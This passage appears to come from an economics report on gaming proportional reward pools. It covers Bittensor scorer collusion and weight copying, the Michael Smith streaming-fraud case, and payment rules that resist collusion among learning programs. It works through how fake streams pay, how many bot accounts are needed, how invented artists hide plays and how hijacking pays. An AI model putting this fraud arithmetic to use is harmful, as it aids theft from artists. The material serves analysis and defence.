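This kind of collusion is much more stable than joint restraint because a scorer that abandons a false consensus usually loses money at once, so no threat of later punishment is needed. If all three scorers give Q a score of 1 and B alone returns to honest scoring, B's share falls from 35% to about 10%.

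Another current rule could reward scorers for leaving the workers unpaid. If no worker earns anything in a round, the scorers also receive the workers' 41%. This could happen if A, B and C each gave a full score to a different worker. No worker would have the support of half the stake, so every score would be clipped to zero. If this went on for long, people who buy the subnet's token would presumably lose confidence in it.

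### Why copying pays

Scorers are supposed to run their own tests of the workers, which costs money. The algorithm can't detect whether they ran the tests, only whether their scores agree.

Suppose three honest scorers with equal stakes estimate P's share of the work at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and give the rest to Q. The consensus is 0.6 for P and 0.4 for Q. The middle scorer keeps its full total of 1, but the other two each lose 0.1 to clipping. A newcomer with a small stake that submits 0.6 and 0.4 also keeps its full total. It earns 11% more per unit of stake than two of the three honest scorers and spends nothing on testing.

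*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation then developing the network, gives a general version of this argument. If a scorer's own report does not change what the workers earn, reporting the consensus maximises the scorer's pay for that round, even when the consensus is wrong. Under the default penalty, a scorer that discovers an excellent new worker before the others gets no credit for it until scorers holding half of the stake agree.

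Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that large scorers have used this copying strategy and earned more than any single honest scorer. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that workers on some subnets ignore requests from scorers with little stake, so a new scorer may be unable to test them. Copying lets the new scorer show good returns anyway and attract delegated stake.

Copying also weakens the protection against collusion. Suppose scorers with 30% of the stake copy the last published consensus. A coalition with another 20% can then keep an inflated score in place, because together they make up half of the stake. The coalition still needs some other way to establish the inflated score.

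### Publishing the scores later

The network's main defence against copying is to delay the release of new scores. Scorers submit them encrypted, and the network reveals them after one or more rounds of about 72 minutes, then uses them to calculate pay. Until then, a copier sees only old scores. If the workers' relative performance has changed, the copied scores will differ from the new consensus and the copier will earn less.

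The working paper tested this defence in a simulation, using about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It added a copier with 5% of the stake to each subnet and compared the copier's pay per unit of stake with the median scorer's. On 20 subnets, the copier earned less than the median scorer once the delay was long enough, and the delay needed ranged from 72 minutes to almost 23 hours. On the other 10, the copier earned at least as much as the median scorer at every delay tested, up to about a day.

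Copying can be profitable even when it earns less than the median. A copier's main alternative is to delegate its stake to an honest scorer and pay the standard 18% commission, so copying is worthwhile as long as it earns more than 82% of the median, which it did on all 30 subnets. Some of the scorers in the real data may also have been copying, which would make the median a poor measure of what honest work earns.

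Delay fails when rankings hardly change, because old scores are still accurate. Bittensor's guide says that "nothing can prevent weight copying" in that case and advises owners to design tasks that require continual improvement. Long delays can also harm good new workers, who may lose their place on the subnet before their scores count.

More recent evidence is limited. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports that TrustedStake, a company that manages delegated stake, said the gap in returns between copiers and other scorers had become negligible. The company has an interest in saying so, and equal returns would still favour copiers because they avoid the cost of testing.

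The working paper suggests two ways to pay scorers for something other than agreeing with the majority. One is to mix in tasks with known answers. If one task in a hundred is a test, the penalty for failing it has to be roughly a hundred times what a scorer gains from one dishonest score. The other is peer prediction, for work that has no correct answer, such as image generation. In one version, two scorers earn money for agreeing about the same task but lose money for agreeing about unrelated tasks, so they gain nothing by giving everything the same score.

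### The designers' case for an honest majority

*BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021), the original design paper, claimed that the network would resist collusion by up to half of the stake. Its formula, which the current algorithm has replaced, gave extra pay to participants that most of the stake trusted. In the paper's simulation, a "cabal" whose members falsely vouched for one another began with 49% of the stake and held about 0.01% after 100 rounds, because new tokens became stake and the larger side kept receiving more of them.

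The simulation treats both sides identically, however. A cabal that began with 51% would wipe out the honest side just as quickly.

The current algorithm also assumes that most of the stake is honest, and even then its protection is limited. Bittensor's specification describes simulations with 512 participants in which honest scorers held 60% of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side had to produce 60% of the useful work if its scorers agreed perfectly, and 73% if their scores typically varied by 40% around the average. One likely reason is that honest scorers who disagree lose pay to clipping, whereas members of a cabal can agree on their scores beforehand.

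The specification therefore acknowledges that a cabal with 40% of the stake could gradually gain a majority if it did at least 30% of the useful work and honest scores varied this much. It reports that variation between 20% and 40% is typical, so the practical limit on a cabal's stake can be well below the half that the 2021 paper claimed.

### How concentrated the stake was

Lui and Sun examined 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

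These figures make the scorers look more concentrated than they were, because most wallets belonged to workers, who do not need stake to earn. Among scorers alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The sum of the scorers' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.06, the same as for about 17 scorers of equal size. Nine of those 17 would be a majority, few enough to coordinate easily. One person can also control several wallets, while a large scorer may be voting with stake that belongs to many people. The data show how small a coalition could be but not whether one formed.

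To make coalitions harder, Lui and Sun propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But large holders could respond by splitting their stake among several wallets, as contributors can under any rule that favours small accounts.

They also conclude that rewards follow stake much more closely than performance. For scorers, reward had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.50 with performance, where 1 would be a perfect match. The strong link to stake is expected, because the formula multiplies a scorer's pay by its stake.

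For workers, the correlation with reward was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and only 0.10 to 0.30 for performance. The performance measure was "trust", which the specification defines as the fraction of a worker's score that remains after clipping. A bad worker has perfect trust if every scorer gives it the same low score, so the low correlation is poor evidence of whether good work paid. A worker's own stake is not part of the pay formula, so the link between stake and reward may exist because successful workers kept their earnings as stake.

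### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Lui and Sun's data end the day before a major change in how Bittensor divides new TAO among its subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest scorers decided each subnet's share. The network then began dividing new TAO in proportion to the price of each subnet's token. It switched to net inflows of TAO in November 2025 and back to prices in June 2026.

Dividing new TAO among subnets by token price offers some protection against workers jointly doing less. Each scorer's scores must add up to 1, so if every worker on a subnet did half as much, their scores and their pay in subnet tokens would not change. But if buyers noticed and the token's price fell, the subnet's share of new TAO would fall too. The price is also a score, which people can inflate by buying tokens. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* points out that subnets which attract more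 capital receive more TAO, which reinforces their lead. The network uses a slow-moving average of the price to make short bursts of buying less effective.

The June 2026 formula also reduces a subnet's share of new TAO if its scorers assign workers' pay to the owner's accounts. The network was already withholding those payments. If two subnets have the same token price and one directs half of its workers' pay to its owner, that subnet gets half as much new TAO as the other. An owner could probably avoid the penalty by running workers under accounts that nobody can link to the owner.

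In April 2026, Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, announced that it was leaving Bittensor and said that Steeves still had authority over the network, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). It also accused Steeves of suspending its subnet's payments. Steeves replied that he had no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Neither side alleged false scoring, but if Covenant AI was right, a subnet could lose its income even if its scorers behaved honestly.

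## Music streaming royalties and automated listeners

Most music streaming services divide a pool of subscription and advertising money among artists in proportion to their plays. A service can't easily tell whether anyone is listening. Between 2017 and 2024 Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected more than $8 million by having automated accounts play songs he owned, most of them generated by AI.

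### What a fake play earns

Streaming services usually pay royalties pro rata, from a proportional-share pool in which plays are the score. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), explains that a service typically sets aside a percentage of its revenue and that each artist receives a share equal to their share of all plays. A second pool pays songwriters in much the same way.

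Suppose that the pool is $1,000,000 and that listeners play 250 million songs, so each play earns 0.4 cents. Somebody then adds 10 million fake plays. The total rises to 260 million, the rate falls to 0.385 cents, and the faker collects

$1,000,000 × 10/260 = about $38,500

An artist with a million real plays now receives $3,846 instead of $4,000. The service pays out the same $1,000,000 as before.

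Faking the plays costs very little. Smith calculated in 2017 that one automated account could play 636 songs a day, or roughly 20,000 a month. At that rate, 10 million plays a month take about 500 accounts. Smith usually bought family plans. If a plan for six people costs $15 a month, each account costs $2.50 a month, or $1,250 for all 500, and brings in about $77 a month.

A fake play costs 0.0125 cents, so cost alone would hardly limit the fraud. The best-reply formula for a pool, √(RS/c) − S, gives a most profitable quantity of about 1.16 billion fake plays, which would take 82% of the money. The risk of detection keeps the numbers down, because a service would surely notice if most of its plays came from 58,000 accounts that never stopped.

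### Who has a reason to stop it

The service loses nothing directly and may gain a little, because the fake accounts pay for their subscriptions. If it keeps 30% of its revenue, it keeps $375 a month from the 500 accounts.

A streaming service has indirect reasons to act against fake plays. Record companies can threaten to withdraw their music, advertisers don't want to pay for adverts that nobody hears, and fake plays distort recommendations. Since 2024, Spotify has passed some of the cost to labels and distributors by charging them a fee for tracks on which it finds flagrant fake streaming.

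The artists bear the loss, but each of them loses too little to notice. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme had no real impact on any artist or songwriter, and that prosecutors disputed this. For a single artist, the lawyers were nearly right. By Smith's own count, the scheme earned about $2.4 million a year from 2019, while Spotify says that it alone paid out $10 billion in 2024. On those figures, an artist earning $10,000 a year would have lost two or three dollars at most. An artist has little reason to investigate a loss that small, even though the losses add up to millions across all artists.

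An organisation that represents many of the people who lose royalties to fraud is therefore well suited to policing it. Music Business Worldwide reported that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects one kind of royalty for American songwriters, played a key role in identifying Smith's fraud.

### The Michael Smith case

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a summary of the operation. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, each running 20 automated listeners. Together the 1,040 listeners generated 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent a play, that was worth $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

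Smith's main problem was a shortage of songs. A service might not notice a few hundred thousand extra plays a day spread across many tracks, but it would notice them on a single track. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote to a partner in 2019. Smith first used a music publicist's catalogue, then offered fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither source provided enough music.

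Smith solved the problem with AI-generated music. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, which later contracted to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the revenue from them. The files were named with random strings of letters and numbers, which Smith replaced with invented titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artists, such as "Calm Knuckles". Under a proportional rule, splitting plays among many artists doesn't raise the total payment, so the extra names served only to conceal the scheme.

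By June 2019 the songs had been played 88 million times and were earning about $110,000 a month. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, an average of 0.3 cents a play.

Press reports differ on how many accounts Smith had, partly because the number changed. The indictment gives 1,040 in October 2017 and as many as 10,000 active at some later points. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million fake plays in one month of 2023. That would take about 4,200 accounts, each making 636 plays a day without a break, which is consistent with both figures in the indictment.

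Companies had suspected Smith almost from the start:

- In March 2018 a distributor, one of the companies that deliver artists' music to streaming services, warned that one song showed signs of fake streaming.
- In October 2018 the same distributor said that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all of Smith's releases.
- In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud.
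- In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective stopped Smith's payments and asked for an explanation.

Smith denied everything each time, and a representative assured the collective that a human had written the songs. Losing one distributor did not end the scheme, because Smith could use others. In March 2023, the month the collective began withholding money, Smith promised a Florida distributor not to commit streaming fraud.

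The indictment alleged that Smith had obtained more than $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to return about $8 million. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years.

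One operator ran thousands of accounts, each following a script that played the songs it was given, so this was not collusion that emerged among learning programs. The conspiracy charge concerned an explicit arrangement between Smith and a few human partners. The case is an example of score inflation in which the fake accounts acted as dishonest scorers, much like Bittensor scorers who favour models they own.

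### How much money AI-made songs take

AI can also reduce other artists' shares of a royalty pool without fraud, by producing songs that people choose to play. The number of uploads is a poor measure of this effect, because a song that nobody plays earns nothing from the pool.

In April 2026, the French streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all new uploads. These tracks attracted only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer judged 85% of those plays fraudulent and paid no royalties on them.

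| Fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer, April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Of new uploads | 44% |
| Of all plays | 1–3% |
| Of all plays, after removing fraudulent ones | about 0.15–0.45% |

In a pool of $1,000,000, the remaining plays of AI-made tracks would be worth roughly $1,500 to $4,500. If Deezer had detected none of the fraud, those tracks would have earned $10,000 to $30,000.

Most fake plays seem to be of music not made by AI. Deezer put fraud at about 8% of all plays in 2025. If fake plays of AI-made tracks were 0.85% to 2.55% of all plays, they made up roughly a tenth to a third of the fraud. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover different periods.

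Deezer may not be typical. It does not recommend the AI-made tracks it detects, so they probably get fewer plays there than they would elsewhere. It also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks over the previous twelve months. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) instead reports that the company removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. Spotify's examples of spam included duplicates and artificially short tracks, so the figure is not a count of AI-generated songs. It also doesn't show how much money the tracks earned. TechSpot puts uploads at around 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year, so many of the removed tracks must have been older, unless the two figures count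 different things.

The payer has less reason to object to AI-made songs that people enjoy. These songs take some share from other artists, as any popular newcomer does, but subscribers get music they want. The evidence so far suggests that this loss is small, and that cheaply made songs have mattered more as a way to hide fake plays.

### A separate pool for each subscriber

Under user-centric payment, a streaming service divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. SoundCloud introduced a version for independent artists in 2021.

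Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month, and $7 of each payment goes to royalties. Ann plays 100 songs, all by one folk singer, and Ben plays 900 songs, all by one rapper. Under pro-rata payment, the service combines the $14 and divides it by number of plays, so the singer gets $1.40 and the rapper gets $12.60. Under user-centric payment, each subscriber's $7 goes to the artist they played, so the singer and the rapper get $7 each.

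The rule limits what a fake account can take, because the account can only direct its own fee. The table shows both rules applied to the 500 accounts from the first example. Of the $1,250 they pay in subscriptions, $875 goes to royalties and the service keeps $375.

| | Pro-rata | User-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions the operator pays for | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Royalties the operator receives | $38,495 | $875 |
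| Operator's profit or loss | +$37,245 | −$375 |
| Other artists' loss | $37,620 | $0 |

The number of plays no longer matters. An account that plays its owner's songs 20,000 times a month earns the owner the same $1.75 as one that plays them once. As long as the service keeps some of each fee, anyone who pays for fake accounts gets back less than they spend.

The economists Gustavo Bergantiños and Juan Moreno-Ternero have turned such properties into axioms in several papers, including *Revenue Sharing at Music Streaming Platforms* (2023). One axiom, click-fraud-proofness, requires that when a single subscriber changes what they play, no artist's payment changes by more than that subscriber's fee. User-centric payment satisfies this axiom, but pro-rata payment does not, since one account in the example moves about $77 with a fee of $2.50. Another axiom requires that an artist receive at least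 the fees of subscribers who played nobody else. The folk singer should therefore receive at least $7 but gets only $1.40 under pro-rata.

Other principles favour pro-rata. One is that two artists with the same number of plays should earn the same amount. User-centric payment violates this principle because an artist's income also depends on how much else their fans play. Much the same argument that Chen and colleagues used for Bitcoin shows that pro-rata is the only rule that satisfies this principle and also prevents artists from gaining by splitting or merging their catalogues.

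The protection also depends on the fraudster paying for the accounts. The US Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* lists account hijacking among the common methods, and a hijacker uses an account that someone else pays for. User-centric payment can make hijacking more attractive. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 but plays nothing for a month. A hijacker who plays one song on that account collects the whole $7 in royalties, which would take 1,750 plays under pro-rata. If the subscriber has played 99 other songs, one fake play still earns 7 cents, compared with 0.4 cents under pro-rata. A single fake play is also much harder to detect than an account that plays music constantly.

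Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero have also studied a rule based on the Shapley value, which splits each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists that subscriber played, so repeat plays earn nothing extra. But a hijacker could take most of a subscriber's fee by playing one song by each of a hundred invented artists. Spreading the same number of plays over more fake artists would therefore earn more under this rule, which it doesn't under pro-rata.

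### The case for keeping pro-rata

Pro-rata payment moves money from the favourites of light listeners to the favourites of heavy listeners. This looks unfair to artists whose fans listen less, but it can help a service keep popular artists. *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) showed that both the service and its artists can prefer pro-rata for this reason.

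Suppose a service has $1,400 to divide between two artists, each with 100 fans who pay equal fees. The first artist will leave if paid less than $400, and the second if paid less than $900. User-centric payment gives each of them $700, so the second leaves and may take 100 subscribers with them. If the second artist's fans account for 70% of plays, pro-rata payment gives the artists $420 and $980, and both stay. An example in which user-centric payment keeps both artists and pro-rata loses one is just as easy to construct, so the better rule depends on which artists have the best alternatives.

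The gains for less popular musicians may also be modest. In 2021 France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, estimated from Deezer and Spotify data that a switch would reduce the royalties of the ten most popular artists by about 17%. Artists ranked below 10,000th would gain about 5% on average, which is very little money for most of them.

The argument about fraud is separate from these estimates, which concern real listening. A service that expects most fraudsters to buy their own accounts has a strong reason to switch. Its reason is weaker if it expects them to steal accounts, or if it can already detect accounts that play music all day.

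### Minimum numbers of plays

Some services have kept pro-rata but stopped paying for the least popular tracks. Since 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 plays over the previous twelve months, and an undisclosed minimum number of listeners, to earn recording royalties. Spotify still pays out the same total, divided among the tracks that qualify. When it announced the rule, it said the excluded tracks had been earning an average of three cents a month each.

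The threshold works well against people who upload huge numbers of songs and wait for stray plays. If someone uploads 100,000 songs and each gets 50 plays a year, those 5 million plays would earn $20,000 at 0.4 cents per play, but they earn nothing under the threshold.

The 1,000-play threshold would have done much less to stop Smith. At the rate reported for 2023, the automated accounts produced about 970 million plays a year, enough to give 970,000 songs 1,000 plays each if they had all been on one service. With thousands of accounts, he could also have met a minimum number of listeners. A threshold makes it harder to spread a small number of fake plays thinly, because a beginner with 100,000 plays a year could bring no more than 100 songs up to 1,000 plays each.

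This protection also costs honest musicians money. A musician with ten songs that get 600 plays each earns nothing, while a musician with one song that gets the same 6,000 plays is paid in full. Payment is therefore not strictly proportional to plays, and the rule rewards concentrating them on fewer tracks.

### Industry and government action in autumn 2026

Smith's history with distributors showed that one company's suspicion achieves little when others will still accept the same customer. *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures* (Fielding, 2026) reports a September 2026 agreement made through IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, and involving groups such as Universal and Sony. Record companies have a more direct interest in policing fraud than streaming services do, because fake plays reduce the record companies' own royalties.

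The industry also wants fraudsters to fear prosecution. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the judge in Smith's case that people see little legal risk in faking plays, according to Cooke. Smith's conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the United States, although Denmark had already convicted someone for it.

On 7 October, the day after Smith's sentencing, the US Copyright Office opened an inquiry that a member of Congress had requested in May. The office asked how common streaming fraud is, how well current methods prevent it, and whether voluntary measures, regulations or new laws would help. Houghton (2026), in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*, adds that the office wants evidence on the link between fraud and AI-generated music. The first comments were due on 23 November, but the office extended the deadline early that month.

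## Changing the payment rule to protect the payer

Under the plain proportional rule, a payer gets good value when contributors compete but pays just as much when they jointly hold back. The payer can keep part of the pool whenever total contributions are low, or leave the formula alone and try to stop learning programs from coordinating.

### What the plain rule does well

Rokhlin and Usov (2018), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of the Proportional Compensation Scheme for a Large Number of Producers*, compared the pool with two other ways of spending the same money. In the first, the payer tells each contributor how much to produce and pays exactly what that costs them, which buys as much output as any scheme can. In the second, the payer announces the best single piece rate that the budget allows. Both require the payer to know everyone's costs, but the pool does not.

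If each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, with total cost rising as a power of output, a pool with very many contributors buys as much output as the best piece rate would, and at least 69% of what a fully informed payer would get.

The payer loses output for two reasons, which can be separated when producing x costs a contributor c·x². Each of n equal contributors receives R/n. The informed payer covers only their costs, so cx² = R/n. Under a piece rate, contributors work until the last unit costs as much as it pays, so 2cx² = R/n. They keep half the money as profit, and output is 29% lower. In the pool, each contributor's extra output also dilutes its own share, so 2cx² = R(n − 1)/n². This lowers output by another 13% with four contributors but only 0.5% with a hundred.

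If unit costs are constant but differ between contributors, the informed payer would give all the work to the cheapest one. Rokhlin and Usov simulated costs spread evenly between 2 and 3. With 100 contributors, the informed payer would get 13% more than the pool, and with 1,000 it would get 4% more. Only about 17 of the 100 and 44 of the 1,000 found it worthwhile to contribute, so a coalition might need far fewer members than there are listed contributors.

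Proportional division can also motivate a weaker worker who would shirk if the best performer took the whole prize. *The Allocation of a Prize* (Dubey and Sahi, 2009) gives an example with two workers. The weaker one produces 2 units by working hard, the stronger one produces 3, and either produces almost nothing by shirking. If the best performer takes everything, the weaker worker can't win while the stronger one works, so no prize is large enough to make both work. Under proportional division, hard work raises the weaker worker's share from almost nothing to 40%, so a prize worth 2.5 times the cost of the work is enough.

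Luck reduces this advantage. When Dubey and Sahi added a random amount between 0 and ε to each worker's output, the winner-take-all prize became the better incentive once ε passed about 2.8, because the weaker worker then had a real chance of winning. They conclude that proportional division usually gets more work out of people whose abilities vary widely.

*Optimal contest design* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2023) lets the payer choose both the prizes and the rule for awarding them. When contributors are equal and the payer can observe their efforts fairly well, one of the best designs gives equal prizes to everyone except the worst performer and ignores effort above a certain level. But the paper's contests always award every prize, so contributors who all do nothing still collect the full amount between them, as they do in a pool.

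### A cap on pay per unit

Suppose the payer promises never to pay more than w for a unit. Contributor i then receives

xᵢ × (R/X or w, whichever is smaller)

With a pool of 100 and a cap of 1.25 per unit of score, the payer pays 1.25 per unit until the total score reaches 80, which uses up the pool. Above 80, the pool is shared in proportion to score, so each extra unit reduces the payment for the others.

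If the usual four contributors collude and each unit costs them 1, they make a profit of 0.25 on every unit up to 80, so producing less would lower their profit. Beyond 80, their income is fixed and more work only adds to their costs. Their joint profit is therefore highest at 80 units.

If they compete, each also gains 0.25 from every extra unit while the total is below 80. Once each gives 20, another unit earns 100 × 60/80², or 0.94, which is less than it costs, so they also stop at 80. They therefore gain nothing by colluding, and the payer receives 80 units instead of the 75 it would get from competition without a cap.

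More generally, colluders stop at X = R/w as long as w is above c. At that total, an extra unit is worth w(n − 1)/n to each of n equal competitors. They also stop there if this is no more than c, so the two outcomes coincide whenever

c < w ≤ nc/(n − 1)

The cap on pay per unit is the rate paid under ordinary competition, which is 1.33 here. A higher cap still helps. With a cap of 2, competitors still give 75 units, but colluders can't profit by cutting below 50 units.

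The cap also works when programs gradually learn to hold back without any threats. In the two-person pool where each program gives either 1 unit or 25, programs whose choices stayed in step could learn that giving 1 paid better. Under a cap of 1.25, giving 1 earns 0.25 and giving 25 earns 6.25 whatever the other program does, so giving 1 no longer looks better even when their choices stay in step.

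Shutting out rivals also harms the payer less. If two of the four contributors drive out the others, their profits double from 5 to 10, but the payer still gets 80 units.

### A reserve in the denominator

A payer can also add a fixed number of points, d, to the total before dividing the pool. Contributor i receives R·xᵢ/(X + d), and the payer keeps the share that belongs to the extra points. The contributors' joint profit is

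R·X/(X + d) − c·X

Another unit adds Rd/(X + d)² to their joint income. Setting this equal to c gives the total that colluders would choose:

X = √(Rd/c) − d

With d = 4, that is √400 − 4 = 16 units. The table compares the two rules for four contributors with a unit cost of 1.

| Rule | Units if they collude | Payer pays | Units if they compete | Payer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pool of 100 | almost 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
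| Cap of 2 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Cap of 1.25 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Reserve of 4 | 16 | 80 | 72 | 95 |
| Reserve of 25 | 25 | 50 | 58 | 70 |

A reserve limits the damage from collusion but leaves agents with an incentive to collude. Perfect colluders supply at most R/(4c) units under any reserve, which is 25 here, and a reserve large enough to reach that maximum weakens competition considerably. Collusion also remains fairly stable. With a reserve of 4, colluders earn 16 each, a lone defector earns 36 and competitors earn 5.6 each, so a discount factor of 0.66 is enough to sustain collusion.

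The reserve's main advantage is that it still works when the cost estimate is poor. If the true unit cost is 1.30, a cap of 1.25 stops all work, but colluders facing a reserve of 4 still give 13.5 units.

The payer must not add the money it withholds under a reserve to later pools, because the pool would then grow until it paid out 100 a round, no matter how little the contributors gave. Carrying money over does not cause this problem under a cap, because no unit ever earns more than w.

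### What these rules cost the payer

Both rules pay out a fraction of the pool that never falls as the total score rises. With a cap, the fraction is wX/R, up to a maximum of 1, and with a reserve it is X/(X + d). Both rules therefore belong to the generalised proportional family that Chen and colleagues defined for Bitcoin's mining reward, so contributors can't gain by splitting or merging their identities. They can still gain by holding back together, as they do with a reserve of 4.

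To choose a good cap, the payer has to know the contributors' unit cost, c. If the cap is below c, no one works, and if it is far above c, colluders can hold back much of their output. For example, when c is 0.50 and the cap is 1.25, competitors produce 150 units but colluders can cut output to 80. Where costs differ, the cap also excludes anyone whose unit cost is above it. Raising the cap whenever output is low would give contributors a reason to work slowly. The fruit farm risked the same problem when it switched to piece rates.

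A payer who knows how much work it wants, but not what the work costs, could buy it from the lowest bidder instead. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi found in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (2024) that this rule generally resisted coordination among learning bidders, since a single fair bid beats all the high ones. The defence is incomplete, because Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs learned to bid far from the competitive level in a first-price auction.

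Letting the payer keep some of the money also gives it a reason to cheat. Under the plain rule it pays 100 whatever the scores are, so it gains nothing by marking everyone down. Under a cap of 1.25 per point, each point it denies saves it 1.25 whenever the total is below 80. Contributors will probably want some way to check the scores before they accept such a rule.

Neither rule stops score inflation, and a cap can encourage a group to inflate its scores together. In a plain pool, colluders collect the full 100 with hardly any points. Under a cap of 1.25 per point, they need 80 points to collect the same amount. If a fake point costs 0.25, they can produce all 80 for 20 and do no work. The payer needs a separate defence against fake points, such as spot checks or, in music streaming, user-centric payment.

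### Penalties and contracts for the whole group

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) gives the classic argument for withholding money. Suppose four partners share everything they produce equally, and nobody can tell who did what. If an extra hour of work produces 20, the partner who works it receives only 5, and so stops working once they would rather have the hour than the 5. To give every partner the full 20, somebody would have to pay out 80 for each extra 20 produced. Holmström proved that no rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can make every member work the efficient amount.

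His remedy is to pay the team in full if it reaches a target and nothing if it falls short. This requires an outsider who can keep the money when the team falls short. The target must also be well chosen, and output must not depend much on luck, or members will sometimes go unpaid through no fault of their own.

A pool differs from Holmström's team because the payer can measure each member's contribution, so competing members already have a reason to work. A target would also deter collusion. If the payer releases the 100 only when the total reaches 90, four contributors can give 22.5 units each and earn a net 2.5 each. If one of them cuts back, or all of them do, the total falls below 90 and nobody is paid, so the group gains nothing by agreeing to do less.

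In 1984 the economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out that whoever keeps the withheld money profits when the team fails, and so could secretly pay one member to make the team miss its target.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a general theory of collusion-proof contracts in the late 1990s. They assumed that colluders can enforce a secret agreement but don't know one another's costs. Each colluder might then lie to the others to get better terms, which limits what the group can achieve. They showed that the payer needs to consider only contracts that leave the group nothing to gain from a secret agreement, because no other contract would serve the payer better.

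Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that collusion need not cost the payer anything in a wide range of such settings. Their method in effect sells the work's value to the group for a fixed fee. Suppose the payer values each of the first 80 units at 1.5 and further units at nothing. It could pay the group 1.5X − 20, up to a maximum of 100, and divide that in proportion to contributions:

| Total units | Value to the payer | Payment to the group | Payer's gain | Group's profit |
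|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 16 | 24 | 4 | 20 | −12 |

The payer gains 20 in every row, so contributors who hold back hurt only themselves. If they produced less than about 13 units, they would owe the payer money, which it may be unable to collect. Che and Kim also assumed that contributors care only about average earnings, and that they accept the contract before they start colluding. Contributors who could jointly threaten not to take part would have more bargaining power.

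### Hiding scores and reshuffling groups

A payer who doesn't know enough about costs or values to write such contracts might instead make it harder for contributors to watch and punish one another. The fruit pickers held back only where they could see who was working fast, so keeping individual scores secret may help.

Keeping contributions secret hides less than it seems to, because each contributor can work out the total from their own pay. If there are only two contributors, each then knows exactly what the other gave. Members of a larger group can't tell who defected, but they can still return to full competition after any unexplained rise in the total.

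The payer would have to add noise or delay to hide the total as well. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) tested something similar with Q-learning programs that chose quantities. Programs that saw only a noisy market price colluded less than programs that saw each other's quantities, but they still colluded. Noisy pay would also make it harder for honest contributors to find their best response and to check that they were paid correctly.

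Reshuffling contributors among several small pools targets retaliation more directly. If 100 contributors work in random groups of four, the chance of meeting a particular rival again in the next round is 3%. But small pools weaken competition. With a unit cost of 1, a single pool of 2,500 shared by all 100 contributors would bring in 2,475 units, while 25 pools of 100, each shared by four contributors, would bring in 1,875. Reshuffling therefore makes most sense where the work is already organized in small groups.

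Cooperation is still possible in theory when players are randomly rematched. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in the 1990s that such players can sustain it if everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, so that one defection eventually spreads through the whole population. Programs would probably find this strategy hard to learn by trial and error, although Calvano and colleagues' rematched Q-learning programs did learn to collude with their new partners.

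Both measures do little against restraint that comes from errors in learning. A program that stores only its own payoffs does not use its rivals' scores. If all the agents run the same program in step, a new partner behaves just like the old one.

### Auditing a program's regret

An audit can test whether programs could have earned more without asking how they came to hold back. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed such a test for price-setting sellers. It uses a strict measure called calibrated regret or swap regret. For each price a seller has charged, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more across all the rounds with that price. A competitive seller's regret should shrink towards zero.

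The test would flag sellers that keep prices high by threatening each other, because each could have earned more in any given round by undercutting. It would also flag programs that charge high prices by mistake. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) counts both behaviors as uncompetitive, whether or not they would legally be collusion.

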